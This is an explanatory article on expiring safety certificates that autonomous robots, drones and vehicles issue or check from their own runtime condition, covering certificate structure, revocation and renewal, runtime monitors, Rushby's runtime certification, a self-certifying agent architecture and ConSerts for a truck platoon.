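# Expiring safety certificates that autonomous systems issue from their own condition and operating limits

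## What an expiring safety certificate says

An expiring safety certificate is a statement that a particular autonomous system is acceptably safe to operate, under stated conditions, until a stated time. The system may be a robot, a driverless car, an aircraft or a software agent. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) calls a system autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision and control. An expiring certificate covers minutes or hours of operation, and its content depends on measurements taken while the system runs, such as battery charge, sensor health and wind strength.

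Ordinary certification happens once, before the system enters service. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues define it as an independent body's determination that a system complies with regulations, and they describe it as a legal assessment, not a scientific one. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins and colleagues point out that a certified system is legally "safe enough", which is weaker than safe. They also note that current approaches often assume a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand and that will not change during the system's life. That assumption is doubtful for a machine that makes its own decisions in surroundings nobody fully controls. Joints wear, sensors drift out of calibration, and people update the software or rearrange the warehouse. The operator can then recall the system and have it certified again, which may be unnecessary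 because many changes do not affect safety. Otherwise, the system keeps running on an approval whose assumptions may no longer hold.

An approval often rests on a safety case. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, use a common definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of ..." that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The top claim in their template covers the system's entire operational life, but all the activities in the guidance take place before deployment, and it leaves managing safety in operation to others.

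Regulators have started to fill this gap for cars. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. The rules require manufacturers to monitor and report performance continuously after deployment, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The drafts relied more on safety cases and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This monitoring should reveal problems in a model of car over time, but an expiring certificate would have to establish whether one particular car, with mud on one camera, is fit for the next half hour.

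### The parts of a certificate

In this invented example, an underwater robot inspects the steel legs of an offshore platform. Its certificate covers 60 minutes of work in currents of up to 0.5 metres per second, provided all its thrusters (the propellers that move it and hold it in place) are working properly. The full certificate has seven parts.

| Part | What it settles | For the inspection robot |
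|---|---|---|
| Subject | Which system, in which configuration | This individual robot, with its present hardware and software version |
| Claim | What the issuer asserts | The risk of a collision or of losing the robot stays below an agreed limit |
| Assumptions | What must be true for the claim to follow from the evidence | All thrusters are healthy; the battery gauge and current meter read correctly |
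| Operating envelope | Which outside conditions and tasks the certificate covers | Visual inspection of one platform leg, in currents up to 0.5 m/s |
| Evidence | Why anyone should believe the claim | The safety case for the design, sea trials, this morning's thruster test |
| Validity period | When reliance may begin and must end | 10:00 to 11:00 |
| Action at expiry | What happens when no valid certificate remains | The robot backs away from the leg and surfaces for recovery |

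An expiring certificate covers a single system, a much narrower subject than in existing law. Under the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), an authority issues an approval certificate for a *type* of automated driving system. A certificate for a type cannot account for the condition of an individual system, such as a worn thruster.

The claim must define "acceptably" with a number, or at least a limit. Hawkins and colleagues treat the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input from outside their method and say that settling it is extremely challenging. Expiring certificates have the same difficulty, because a second party could not check "safe for 60 minutes" near a platform leg if nobody has agreed what risk is tolerable there.

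The car industry calls the operating envelope the operational design domain. The Commission defines this as the operating conditions under which a given system "is specifically designed to function", including restrictions of environment, geography and time of day. The robot's limit of 0.5 metres per second is part of this domain. The health of the thrusters is part of the robot's runtime state, meaning the condition of its components, energy, sensor quality and software version at a given moment. Both matter because either can change while the other stays the same, as when a thruster fails in a calm sea.

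A runtime monitor checks during operation whether a stated condition still holds. The robot might carry one monitor that compares the measured current with the limit of 0.5 metres per second and another that compares each thruster's speed with its power draw. Fisher, Collins and colleagues give the example of a sensor that should report 20 times a second. If the rate falls to 10, the system can infer a malfunction. They note that a sensor reporting at the right rate with wrong values is often harder to catch. In the robot's case, a miscalibrated current meter could keep the monitor from detecting that the current exceeds the limit. Some assumptions therefore have no monitor, and the certificate should list them, because anyone relying on it has to take them on trust.

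The last row of the table is the fallback, the safe action that the system takes when no valid certificate remains. For cars, European law defines a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which ends with the vehicle in a stable, stopped state. Stopping is less suitable for the robot, which would drift into the platform if it cut its motors, or for an aircraft, which has to land. The fallback also has to work in the conditions that ended the certificate. If the robot's fallback is to surface, separate evidence must show that it can do so on a low battery with a thruster out. Hawkins and colleagues make a similar demand when they split the safety argument into one claim for operation inside the defined context and another for operation outside it.

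### Who issues it and who relies on it

The issuer produces the certificate, and the relying party acts on it. Here the relying party is the supervisor on the support ship, who lets the robot work close to the platform. Computer security has a well-developed account of these roles. *RFC 9334* sets out an architecture for remote attestation, in which one device gives another evidence about its own condition, such as the software it is running. An "attester" produces evidence about itself, a "verifier" appraises the evidence and vouches for a result, and a relying party uses the result. The document compares one arrangement to a passport. The citizen supplies a birth certificate, the agency issues the passport, and the immigration desk relies on it. The robot's own report that its thrusters are healthy corresponds to the birth certificate.

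A system could nevertheless issue a certificate about itself, and Robu, Flynn and Lane asked for something close to this in *Train robots to self-certify their safe operation* (2018). Fisher, Collins and colleagues use "self-certification" to mean that the system assesses whether it remains within the bounds under which people certified it. They do not expect it to re-certify itself. Their definition of certification requires an independent body, so this self-assessment does not qualify. It is closer to a manufacturer's declaration about its product, and they describe the system as acting on the manufacturer's behalf.

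The weakness of a self-issued certificate is that one fault can corrupt both the system and its report. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) studies a roadside computer that decides whether to give an approaching emergency vehicle a green light. In that study, a separate component attests to the computer's integrity, because a tampered machine can return any answer. An outside issuer avoids this problem but needs a working connection. *RFC 9334* lists an unreachable verifier among the ways the passport arrangement can fail, and a robot among steel columns under the sea will often be out of contact.

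A mixture seems most likely for a robot like this one. An outside body would approve the limits before the dive, the robot would measure itself against them, and a computer on the ship would check the measurements whenever the link allowed. *RFC 9334* permits such combinations, since one entity can hold several roles. Someone other than the issuer has to be able to check the certificate, so just a green light on the robot's hull would not qualify.

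### How a certificate changes

*Expiry* is the simplest change. At 11:00 the robot's certificate lapses, even if nothing has gone wrong, and the robot surfaces.

*Revocation* is the withdrawal of a certificate before it expires. If a thruster fails at 10:20, an assumption becomes false and the claim no longer follows from the evidence, so the certificate can't be relied on for its remaining 40 minutes.

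*Narrowing* replaces the certificate with one that permits less. After the thruster failure, the issuer might allow the robot ten minutes to return to the ship, in currents up to 0.2 metres per second, with no further inspection. In European law, the Commission's definition of a "control strategy" already includes temporary performance restrictions, such as a lower maximum speed. Narrowing does not guarantee safety, because the new certificate needs evidence about a robot with one thruster missing, and trials with all thrusters working do not supply it. If nobody has tested the robot in that condition, the issuer should revoke the certificate.

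*Renewal* means issuing a new certificate on fresh evidence. Restarting the clock at 11:00 because of the morning's thruster test would extend the old certificate without new evidence. Renewal also takes time. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) counts the time to generate a new safety guarantee, communicate it, verify it and hand over to it, and its scheduler starts early enough to cover all four steps. If these steps took the robot's issuer five minutes, renewal would have to begin by 10:55. The design defaults to a fallback state when the system crosses a safety threshold, but it does not guarantee that a replacement will arrive. A safe robot with a poor connection to its operator could therefore spend much of its day surfacing.

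### Why a clock is not enough

A certificate can rely on a time limit alone only where something bounds how fast the situation can get worse. Malik (2026), in *CIPS*, works out how long a system can use a computed safety guarantee before it must refresh it. In one example, a vehicle must stay at least 3 metres behind another, and the gap can close at no more than 8.5 metres per second. From a gap of, say, 20 metres, the guarantee lasts (20 − 3) / 8.5 = 2 seconds, less an allowance for the 0.3 seconds between the follower's updates and the 0.1 seconds a new message takes to arrive. The follower needs no monitor during that interval, provided the bound on closing speed is right.

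The certificate's expiry time accounts for gradual changes such as battery drain, and an estimate of that drain would go into the calculation of the robot's 60 minutes. It can't account for sudden changes. A thruster that sucks in rope fails at once, and this can happen as easily in the first minute as in the last. Handling such failures requires a monitor and a way to revoke the certificate.

A shorter validity period limits how long people can rely on a certificate that has become false without anyone noticing. Internet security has long faced this problem with digital certificates, which tie an identity to a cryptographic key. An older standard, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *3.3.6 Validity Period*, warns that a longer period makes it more likely that some change will force revocation. Housley (2024), in *RFC 9608 NoRevAvail for Public Key Certificates*, notes that issuers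 often provide no revocation information for short-lived certificates, which expire before news of a revocation could spread. The robot's issuer could do the same with 30-second certificates, but renewal would then have to succeed 120 times an hour over an unreliable link.

The age of the evidence is a further trap. If the thruster test took place at 09:20 and the certificate runs from 10:00, the test is already 40 minutes old at issue and 100 minutes old at expiry. Nikou and colleagues separate three conditions that a plain yes-or-no check runs together. The evidence must be valid (it reports no violation), it must be fresh, and the decision must arrive while it is still of use. They express the last two as margins, neither of which may be negative:

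$$\text{freshness margin} = F_{\max} - (t_d - t_a)$$

$$\text{response margin} = D - (t_d - t_r)$$

Here $t_a$ is the time at which the system generated the evidence, $t_r$ the time of the request and $t_d$ the time of the decision. $F_{\max}$ is the maximum age the policy allows. $D$ is the time available for the decision, which for an approaching vehicle is at most its distance divided by its speed. If the robot were 10 metres from a gap between two steel braces and moving at 0.5 metres per second, the decision on whether to let it enter would have to be made within 20 seconds.

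The distinction mattered in tests that combined a driving simulator with real security hardware. In a model that ignored how the security checks behave, an authorisation was usable at every tested combination of distance, speed and evidence age. With the hardware's measured behaviour included, it was usable at only three quarters of them, and every other combination failed because the evidence was too old. A plain check would have reported "trusted" in those failed cases. The reason for a refusal also shows the remedy, which is a new measurement if the evidence is stale and a faster process if the decision is late.

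### One idea under several names

The complete certificate, with all seven parts and all four kinds of change, is still mostly a proposal. Its pieces come from lines of research that developed separately and use different terms. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) lists "dynamic assurance cases", "runtime certification", "adaptive or evolving safety cases" and "through-life assurance" among the labels for closely related work. Malik likewise complains that researchers in control engineering and those in computer networking derive separate rules for when to refresh old information.

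The word "certificate" can cause confusion because its meaning varies by field. Vehicle regulators use it for an approval document, security engineers for a signed file, and control theorists for a piece of mathematics. A barrier certificate, for example, is a function of the system's state that proves the system will stay, or will probably stay, out of an unsafe region. Such a proof can also go out of date. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) gives the example of a drone in a warehouse whose floor plan changes, and therefore proposes monitoring the certificate during flight. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) starts from a statistical certificate, a bound on how often a system fails within a defined range of disturbances, and suggests that a monitor trigger a minimum-risk manoeuvre when conditions such as extreme weather fall outside that range. In the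 terms used for the robot, both papers supply evidence and a monitor for part of the claim, but neither a barrier function nor a failure bound specifies who may rely on it or until when.

Abeywickrama and colleagues come closer to the full idea. Their framework covers assurance before deployment, during operation and after modifications, and they illustrate it with a wheeled robot that patrols a nuclear store. The robot slows down when the radiation dose passes one threshold, and halts and waits for retrieval when it passes a higher one. In effect, the robot first narrows its operating limits and then resorts to a fallback. So far they have built only the pre-deployment part of the framework.

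## Proposals for systems that check their own certified limits

*Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) describes how part of certification could move into operation for software that settles its configuration at installation or while running. The configuration data for an airliner's shared computers could run to 50,000 lines, and a mistake in them could disrupt many functions at once. Testing every possible configuration is very difficult, but an individual system may configure itself only once. Rushby suggested that software could check that single configuration just before installing it, against the requirements that a certifier would otherwise have applied at the design stage.

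In his view, only automated calculations can move in this way, and people still make the human judgements. Suppose a minor function must follow a fixed protocol when it uses a critical resource. At the design stage, a certifier might want proof that the function always follows the protocol. The just-in-time alternative is to generate a monitor from the protocol and have it block any step that breaks the rules.

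Checking safety while a system runs can also be easier than checking it at the design stage. Design engineers have to anticipate every state the system might reach, while a running system need only consider the states it can reach from its current one, perhaps only a short way ahead. For the underwater inspection robot, that means one platform leg, today's current and a battery at a known charge. This is probably the best technical argument for certificates that last minutes or hours. But the calculation has to finish in time, and Rushby calls the computation required "formidable" when software must work out a complete safe strategy against anything its surroundings might do. Choosing among strategies that engineers prepared beforehand takes less computation. The argument also assumes that the system reads its present state correctly, which a faulty system may not do.

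### A safety argument written as a theorem

A year later, Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, put the safety argument into a form that a computer can work with:

$$A_1, \ldots, A_n, S \vdash R$$

$S$ is the system or its design, $R$ is the safety requirement, and $A_1$ to $A_n$ are the assumptions. The symbol $\vdash$ means "proves", so anyone who accepts everything on its left must also accept $R$. For the inspection robot, $R$ might be that it does not strike the platform leg. $A_1$ could be that all thrusters work, $A_2$ that the current stays at or below 0.5 metres per second, and $A_3$ that the current meter reads correctly. $S$ would describe the robot's hull, thrusters and control software.

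Rushby would turn the doubts that safety arguments usually contain into further assumptions. For example, an engineer would write that the robot keeps clear of the leg *if* the current stays below the limit, instead of writing that it will presumably keep clear. Engineers can ask what evidence supports such an assumption, what could make it false and what would happen then, and in some cases a monitor can check it during operation. Some advocates of safety cases instead follow the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose model of argument attaches a qualifier such as "presumably" to the conclusion. Rushby objects that automated proof tools cannot work with "presumably".

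If the current rises to 0.6 metres per second, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to this robot. The robot may still be safe, since it might already be alongside the ship. Rushby makes the more general point that a system may not need a given assumption for what it is doing at that moment, so his suggested responses range from logging the failure to starting a recovery. The issuer of an expiring certificate has less freedom because the relying party depends on the whole argument. Once an assumption fails, the issuer should revoke or narrow the certificate unless a separate argument shows that the present task never depended on that assumption.

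Rushby did not want this approach to replace the work done before deployment. He thought traditional methods already made accidents rare inside the anticipated operating envelope, and that the remaining problems lay outside it, for example after major structural damage. A companion paper, *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?* (Rushby, 2008), applies the approach to onboard software for preventing loss-of-control accidents. Such software will rarely run, but it must work when it does and must not cause new malfunctions the rest of the time.

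### What a monitor can guarantee

According to Rushby, monitoring can ensure only what computer scientists call safety properties ("nothing bad happens"), not liveness properties ("something good eventually happens").

A monitor can observe only a finite stretch of behaviour. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) works out, with computer-checked proofs, which properties such an observation can settle. A single collision refutes the rule "the robot never strikes the leg", but no collision-free period can confirm it, because the robot may still strike the leg later. The robot's return confirms the rule "the robot eventually returns to the ship", but no delay can refute it, because the robot may still come back. A monitor can therefore block a movement that would cause a collision, if it acts early enough, but it can never declare the return overdue.

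*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) recounts how an early definition of "monitorable" covered only safety properties, while a later one also included properties that a monitor can confirm. In Bollig's (2026) lecture notes in *Runtime Verification*, a monitor therefore has three possible verdicts: true, false and undecided. Some rules always stay undecided. For example, if a drone must keep reporting its position forever, with no limit on the time between reports, no finite record can show whether it has complied.

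A deadline lets a monitor detect that a required action has not happened. Rushby describes an airliner whose engines stopped while other tanks still held fuel, then gives the example rule that "the fuel pumps should activate at least once per hour". The rule is broken once an hour passes without the pumps running. The deadline must also be short enough to prevent the failure, and an hour is too long if an engine can run dry in 40 minutes.

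The same reasoning limits what monitoring can contribute to a certificate. "No collision between 10:00 and 11:00" has a deadline, so a monitor can eventually confirm it, but only at 11:00, when the certificate has expired. Until then the verdict is "undecided". The promise about the coming hour has to come from the theorem and its assumptions, some of which are themselves forecasts. A meter can show that the current is below the limit now, but not that it will stay there until 11:00. The issuer therefore needs either a trustworthy forecast or proof that the robot can still reach its fallback after the current has crossed the limit.

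### From a letter in *Nature* to an architecture

In a January 2018 letter to *Nature*, Robu and colleagues asked that robots in hazardous places be required to certify their own safe operation. Their examples were robots that inspect oil and gas equipment, monitor offshore wind turbines, survey undersea power networks and maintain nuclear reactors. They worried that a robot that adapts to its surroundings may learn a flawed model of them, or a risky habit, and then damage the equipment it was sent to inspect. They therefore proposed that the robot collect data while it works and check the data against its mission plan, with minimal input from human operators.

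The letter gives no method, and a mission plan is a weak standard on its own. A robot can depart from its plan to avoid a diver, or hit a cable because it followed a bad plan. It needs to compare itself with the conditions under which people judged it safe. A 2018 paper on self-certifying systems by Fisher and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the letter, proposes an architecture for doing this. Its central component is an "agent", software that makes the high-level decisions a human pilot or operator used to make. The agent uses four models.

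Engineers build the *safety model* from the original certification by putting the safety case's assumptions, expected conditions and planned responses to hazards in a form that software can query. The *self model* describes the components and how each should behave. It is kept up to date by measurements and by prognostic methods, which estimate how much useful life a wearing part has left. The *task model* holds the goals and schedule, such as which turbine blades to inspect and in what order. The *interaction model* covers what the system must report to its operators and how it should explain its decisions. To plan an inspection, the agent combines the task with the limits in the safety model and the abilities in the self model. Runtime monitors, which engineers derive from the original certification, alert the agent when events depart from expected behaviour.

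The paper's worked example is a drone that must send its flight status to a ground station at least once per second. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, the rule reads:

$$\Box\,\Diamond_{\leq 1}\ \text{send}(\text{flightStatus}, \text{user})$$

The box means "always" and the diamond with its subscript means "within one second". Because the rule has a deadline, a monitor can catch a violation. The self model also contains a definition of a working antenna:

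$$\text{working}(\text{antenna}) \iff \text{send}(x, \text{user}) \land \text{receive}(y, \text{user})$$

In words, the antenna works if and only if the drone can both send to the user and receive from the user. When the antenna fails, events run as follows:

1. The drone's health monitoring detects damage, and the self model now records that the antenna is not working.
2. A monitor linked to the safety model infers that the drone cannot send, so it can no longer meet the once-per-second rule.
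3. The monitor notifies the agent of a safety-critical communication failure.
4. The agent assesses how serious the failure is. If only the receiving side has failed, the drone can go on sending and still satisfy the rule. Otherwise the agent looks for other equipment that could do the job, or for a way to reconfigure the software. If nothing works, it makes an emergency landing.
5. The interaction model determines how the agent involves people along the way.

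The inference in step 2 that the drone cannot send does not follow from the definition of a broken antenna, which also covers a drone that can send but not receive. The mistake is on the cautious side, and step 4 corrects it. But a simpler design that went straight from the alarm to a landing would bring down a drone that was still obeying its rule. A self model with separate entries for the transmitter and the receiver would avoid this.

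The example also shows the benefit of the self model, which lets a monitor raise the alarm as soon as the damage occurs instead of waiting for a second to pass without a message. The ground station has no such model, and a drone with a dead transmitter can't report that its permission has lapsed. Under the reporting rule, however, one second of silence is enough to alert the operator.

Fisher and colleagues do not expect the drone to recertify itself. In terms of an expiring certificate, the drone can trigger revocation when it has left its certified bounds or is about to, and it can carry out the fallback, but people must handle renewal outside the old limits. The 2018 paper describes a design and leaves building and deploying such systems to future work.

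### Letting people move the limits

The drone's certified bounds stay fixed while its software checks them. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) covers how people should set and change those bounds. It replaces the single pass-or-fail decision with a list of permitted pairs of uses and contexts, which people keep revising as they learn more. A delivery drone might be allowed to carry parcels over an industrial park with little public traffic, and later gain or lose permission for other pairs.

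The revision draws on three kinds of testing. Early-phase testing is done in a laboratory or on a computer model, where design changes are still cheap. In transitional testing, engineers deliberately put the system into hard real-world situations, under close control, to find where it fails. Confirmatory testing is supervised deployment within the permitted pairs, and is also used to find cases in which the system works as designed but its users wanted something else. Developers can return to an earlier kind of testing at any point. The process is modeled on drug approval, in which a regulator first allows limited use under careful oversight and widens it as evidence accumulates. The paper acknowledges that drug procedures do not transfer directly. One difference that matters for certificates is that a software update can change a robot overnight, whereas a drug's composition stays the same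 after approval.

A small example shows how a mathematical model can inform the choice of pairs. A drone and a ground robot deliver parcels in the same streets. If the drone loses its wireless connection it has to land where it is, and the danger is that it lands on the ground robot. The designers represent the streets as a grid and use a Markov decision process, a model in which each choice leads to various next states with given probabilities. They leave two of the probabilities open. One is $p_1$, the chance of losing the connection, and the other is $p_2$, the chance that a grounded drone gets it back. The ground robot is outside their control, so they assume that it moves at random. The mission requirement is

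$$\neg\text{Crash}\ \mathcal{U}\ \text{Goal}$$

which means that no crash occurs before the drone reaches its goal, and that it does reach it. The designers then compute how likely the best flight policy is to satisfy the requirement for different values of $p_1$ and $p_2$. If the answer is acceptable only when $p_1$ is small, the drone should have permission to fly only where coverage is good.

This proposal and the four-model architecture fit together fairly well because they work at different speeds. People might revise the permitted pairs over weeks or months, while the drone could check from second to second whether it is still within one of them. An expiring certificate would need both the revisions and the checks. Connecting them is hard because a drone can observe that it has lost its signal, but one short flight gives very little information about whether the underlying probability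 $p_1$ has changed.

Ufuk Topcu, who co-wrote the paper, is now working on a larger continuation at the University of Texas at Austin. Levy (2026) reports in *Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems* that the project involves researchers from six universities and treats certification as "lifelong, or dynamic". They are studying how to record what designers, operators and users each expect of a safe system, and how to verify components that keep learning. They are also studying how guarantees weaken outside tested conditions, which is the topic most relevant to expiring certificates because it directly affects how far an issuer can rely on old evidence. The test domains are shipboard firefighting and countermeasures against underwater mines. The university's announcement describes plans and does not yet report results.

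### Faults that leave no trace

All these proposals depend on detecting when an assumption has failed, which is sometimes impossible. Rushby himself gives the example of an airliner whose flight-data unit restarted assuming that at most one of its accelerometers was faulty, when two were. He remarks that fault tolerance would be easy if systems could always detect their faulty components.

Bollig gives the problem an exact form. Imagine an observer who sees a signal at every step but cannot see faults directly. In one of his examples, the signal changes permanently two steps after a fault, so the observer soon finds out. In another, the signal looks the same whether or not a fault has occurred, and no monitor can ever tell the difference, however clever its software. In a further example the signal always changes eventually, but after a delay with no upper limit. An expiring certificate needs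 a limit, and Bollig's notation can express the requirement:

$$G(e \rightarrow X^{D} K_a P e)$$

At all times ($G$), if the error $e$ occurs, then $D$ steps later ($X^D$) the observer $a$ knows ($K_a$) that it has occurred in the past ($P$). The delay $D$ affects how far the robot must stay from the leg. If a thruster fault takes 5 seconds to detect and the current is 0.5 metres per second, the robot could drift 2.5 metres before anyone or anything reacts. It would have to work at least that far away, with more room for the time it takes to recover.

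Engineers can use a model of the system to check before deployment whether a design meets this condition. If it doesn't, they can add a sensor or list the undetectable fault among the certificate's unmonitored assumptions. The check depends on the model's accuracy and will miss any fault the model leaves out.

Rushby's remedy for assumptions that a monitor can't check is anomaly detection. Software records how the system behaves during thorough testing, and a monitor later raises an alarm when behaviour departs from that record. He prefers a record of tests to a model extracted from the program's code, because the code already contains any faulty assumption, so the resulting behaviour would look normal under the model. Anomaly detection can catch problems that nobody thought to write down, but it also produces false alarms, since unfamiliar behaviour may just mean that the tests missed a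 harmless situation. Where that is the likelier explanation, Rushby would log the event and carry on. Logging is a sensible way to gather evidence, but the issuer of a certificate still faces the difficult decision of how many unexplained anomalies to tolerate before revoking it.

### When the fault is in the system doing the checking

A damaged system may report that it is healthy. Rushby gives two answers to this problem for components that publish descriptions of their own abilities. One is to trust only components that people have certified as having enough internal redundancy to publish accurate but weaker claims as they fail, and finally to shut down cleanly. The other is to compare several components and outvote the faulty ones.

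Voting works well for sensors that report a range instead of a single number. Suppose the inspection robot has three current meters, which report 0.35–0.45, 0.40–0.50 and 0.70–0.80 metres per second. If at most one is faulty, the true value must lie within at least two of the ranges, so it is between 0.40 and 0.45. In general, $2f + 1$ sensors can tolerate $f$ faulty ones. A sensor working in poor conditions can also widen its range, which gives the issuer an early reason to narrow the certificate. If the combined range grew to 0.40–0.55, the robot could no longer rule out a current above its limit. Voting can fail when more than $f$ sensors are faulty. For example, if weed clogged all three meters in the same way, they would agree on a wrong range.

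The robot may need to diagnose a fault only precisely enough to choose a response. Rushby points to a NASA system for jet engines in which the only responses to any fault were to leave the engine alone, reduce its power, shut it down or set off its extinguisher. The choice may be simpler for a robot with an expiring certificate, which could continue, narrow its operating limits or fall back.

Fisher and colleagues rely on verifying the monitor, which is usually much simpler than the system it watches and so easier to prove correct. They also suggest building a model in which any subsystem can fail at any time, then using a model checker, a program that examines every state of the model, to establish that the system always responds safely. This would address errors in the decision-making, but it would not help a correct agent that acts on a false sensor reading unless the model includes that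 kind of failure.

### Conditions that nobody thought to monitor

Fisher and colleagues expected to write their first monitors by hand, because safety cases are so large and informal that extracting conditions from them automatically would be very complex. An engineer who reads hundreds of pages to find those conditions may well miss some.

In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) offer a more systematic procedure. For each element of the safety case, they ask what could foreseeably happen in operation to defeat it. For each such challenge, they specify what to monitor, how to judge the result and what value should trigger a response. Their example is a self-driving car's object detection system.

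| Element of the safety case | How operation could undermine it | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Detection meets its safety requirement | The fleet misses more pedestrians than expected | Misses per 1,000 miles exceed the test rate by 10% |
| The tests cover the operating conditions | Cameras meet unfamiliar light, surfaces or colours | Images fall outside the range used in testing |
| The test vehicle represents the real one | Someone changes a sensor or processor | Notice of a modification |
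| The design contains no hazardous errors | People find faults in the software during operation | Notice of an error in object detection |

Linking each monitor to the claim it protects lets a reviewer see which claims have no monitor. It can't reveal a challenge that nobody foresaw. Some monitors are also hard to build. For example, a car that fails to detect a pedestrian has no record of the miss unless another sensor or a person supplies one.

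Many of these monitors are too slow to protect an individual journey, where a car may need to stop within half an hour. If the tests found 2 misses per 1,000 miles, the monitor would trigger at 2.2. A fleet would need to drive roughly 200,000 miles before a difference that small stood out from chance by two standard deviations (440 misses where 400 were expected). Such a monitor can still show that the evidence behind every car's certificate is weaker than people believed.

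In Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's procedure, people assess how a trigger affects the safety case. Unless they find a good rebuttal, for instance that other sensors are making up for the shortfall, they restrict where or how fast the vehicles may drive, or ground the fleet. The procedure still needs trials by independent engineers and evidence from operation that the resulting monitors work.

Abeywickrama and colleagues try to make the link between monitors and the safety argument readable by software. In their design, a claim in the safety case is labelled "reopened" if the matching assumption is violated or a numerical confidence score falls below a set threshold, such as 0.95. After a change, further analysis sorts claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, so that engineers can replace only the evidence they need to. Their existing tool regenerates part of the safety argument when formal verification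 results change, but they still insert the labels that tie claims to monitors by hand.

### Who has the authority to certify

Even a system with perfect monitors could not certify itself in the ordinary legal sense, which requires an independent body. Rushby accepts this, calling certification "ultimately a human judgement" and doubting that anyone could or should mechanise it completely. He proposes that people decide in advance which risks are tolerable, which assumptions matter and which calculations they trust, and that the system later perform those calculations with fresh data.

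Regulators would then be approving a procedure for issuing certificates as well as a machine, and the rules for doing so do not yet exist. Fisher and colleagues left open what a "certified" autonomous system is. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026) still lists among the open problems how assurance evidence should evolve after deployment and how formal results should map onto existing safety standards. It also argues that a safety case should show the assumptions it depends on instead of presenting safety as a single yes or no.

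A regulator could reasonably give a system more freedom to restrict itself than to extend its own permissions, because a robot that wrongly widens its certificate may hit the platform, while one that wrongly narrows it usually loses an afternoon of work. Restriction has risks too. Rushby mentions an airliner whose displays went blank because software misclassified a real, violent roll as a sensor error and reset the system while the pilots were trying to recover. So before a system is allowed to withdraw its own permission to operate, someone has to approve what it will do next.

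## Certificates assembled and checked by machine during operation

Before a system enters service, engineers can list every level of operation it may drop to when it loses a permission, along with the conditions for each level. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp of Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, built Conditional Safety Certificates, or ConSerts, on this idea. Engineers write the certificate at design time and leave some of its conditions open. The running system fills in those conditions and determines which level it qualifies for. Schneider's doctoral thesis, *Conditional safety certification for open adaptive systems* (2014), treats the result as a runtime safety certificate that helps the system determine for itself whether it is currently safe to run.

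The original problem was how to certify the safety of machines that meet for the first time in the field. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2015) uses the example of a tractor towing a baler, which rolls cut hay into bales. The baler can take over the tractor's speed and steering, and the two may come from different manufacturers. At the time, such automation worked only for particular pairs that the manufacturers had analysed together, and there are too many possible pairs to analyse them all. With ConSerts, each manufacturer certifies its own machine, subject to conditions that the other machine must meet.

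A *guarantee* is a safety property that a machine offers, such as not accelerating unexpectedly from standstill. A *demand* is a property it needs from another machine. *Runtime evidence* is any yes-or-no condition the machine can check during operation. Boolean logic (combinations of "and" and "or") specifies which demands and evidence each guarantee requires. Engineers rank the guarantees from best to worst, and the last one is a default that always holds because it permits so little. Evaluation starts with the machines that need nothing from any other. Their guarantees determine which demands are met for the machines that depend on them, and this continues up to the whole application, which offers the best guarantee whose conditions hold.

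The highest of the baler's three levels permits full automation anywhere, the middle level permits it only in certain areas, and the default rules out automated steering and starting from a standstill. The middle level makes sense because unexpected acceleration is more dangerous near houses, where bystanders are more common. The baler could use satellite positioning and a map to determine which rule applies, but that mechanism would also have to be safe.

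Safety experts or an authorised body check the whole argument by hand before issuing a ConSert. Rushby proposed a similar division of labour between people and machines.

### A platoon of two trucks

Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, work through a ConSert for two trucks that drive close together to save fuel. A person drives the leading truck, and software controls the speed of the follower. The gap must be long enough for the follower to stop safely even if the leader brakes as hard as it can:

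$$d = \left[\, v_F\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_F + \rho a)^2}{2b_F} - \frac{v_L^2}{2b_L} \,\right]_+$$

Here $v_F$ and $v_L$ are the speeds of the follower and leader, and $\rho$ is the follower's reaction time. The follower may accelerate at up to $a$ during that time, then brakes at $b_F$ or harder. The leader brakes at no more than $b_L$. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

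Engineers can assume the worst value for each quantity or measure it on the road. Assuming the worst is simpler to defend, but it usually makes the gap larger than necessary. Measuring allows a smaller gap, but the monitor must meet the safety level assigned to the hazard it guards against, which in this case is the strictest in the car industry's scheme.

The leader measures its own speed and sends it to the follower. A reading that is too high is dangerous because the formula then overestimates the leader's braking distance. If the leader reports 80 km/h and $b_L$ is 9.81 metres per second squared, the calculated braking distance is 25.2 metres. At a true speed of 78 km/h the leader needs only 23.9 metres to stop, and at 76 km/h only 22.7. The follower must therefore add about 1.2 metres to the gap if the reading may be 2 km/h too high, and about 2.5 metres if it may be 4 km/h too high.

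These two error limits give the follower two levels of platooning, close and wide:

$$\text{close} = C \land F \land L_2 \qquad\qquad \text{wide} = C \land F \land L_4$$

$$L_2 = W \land E \qquad\qquad L_4 = E$$

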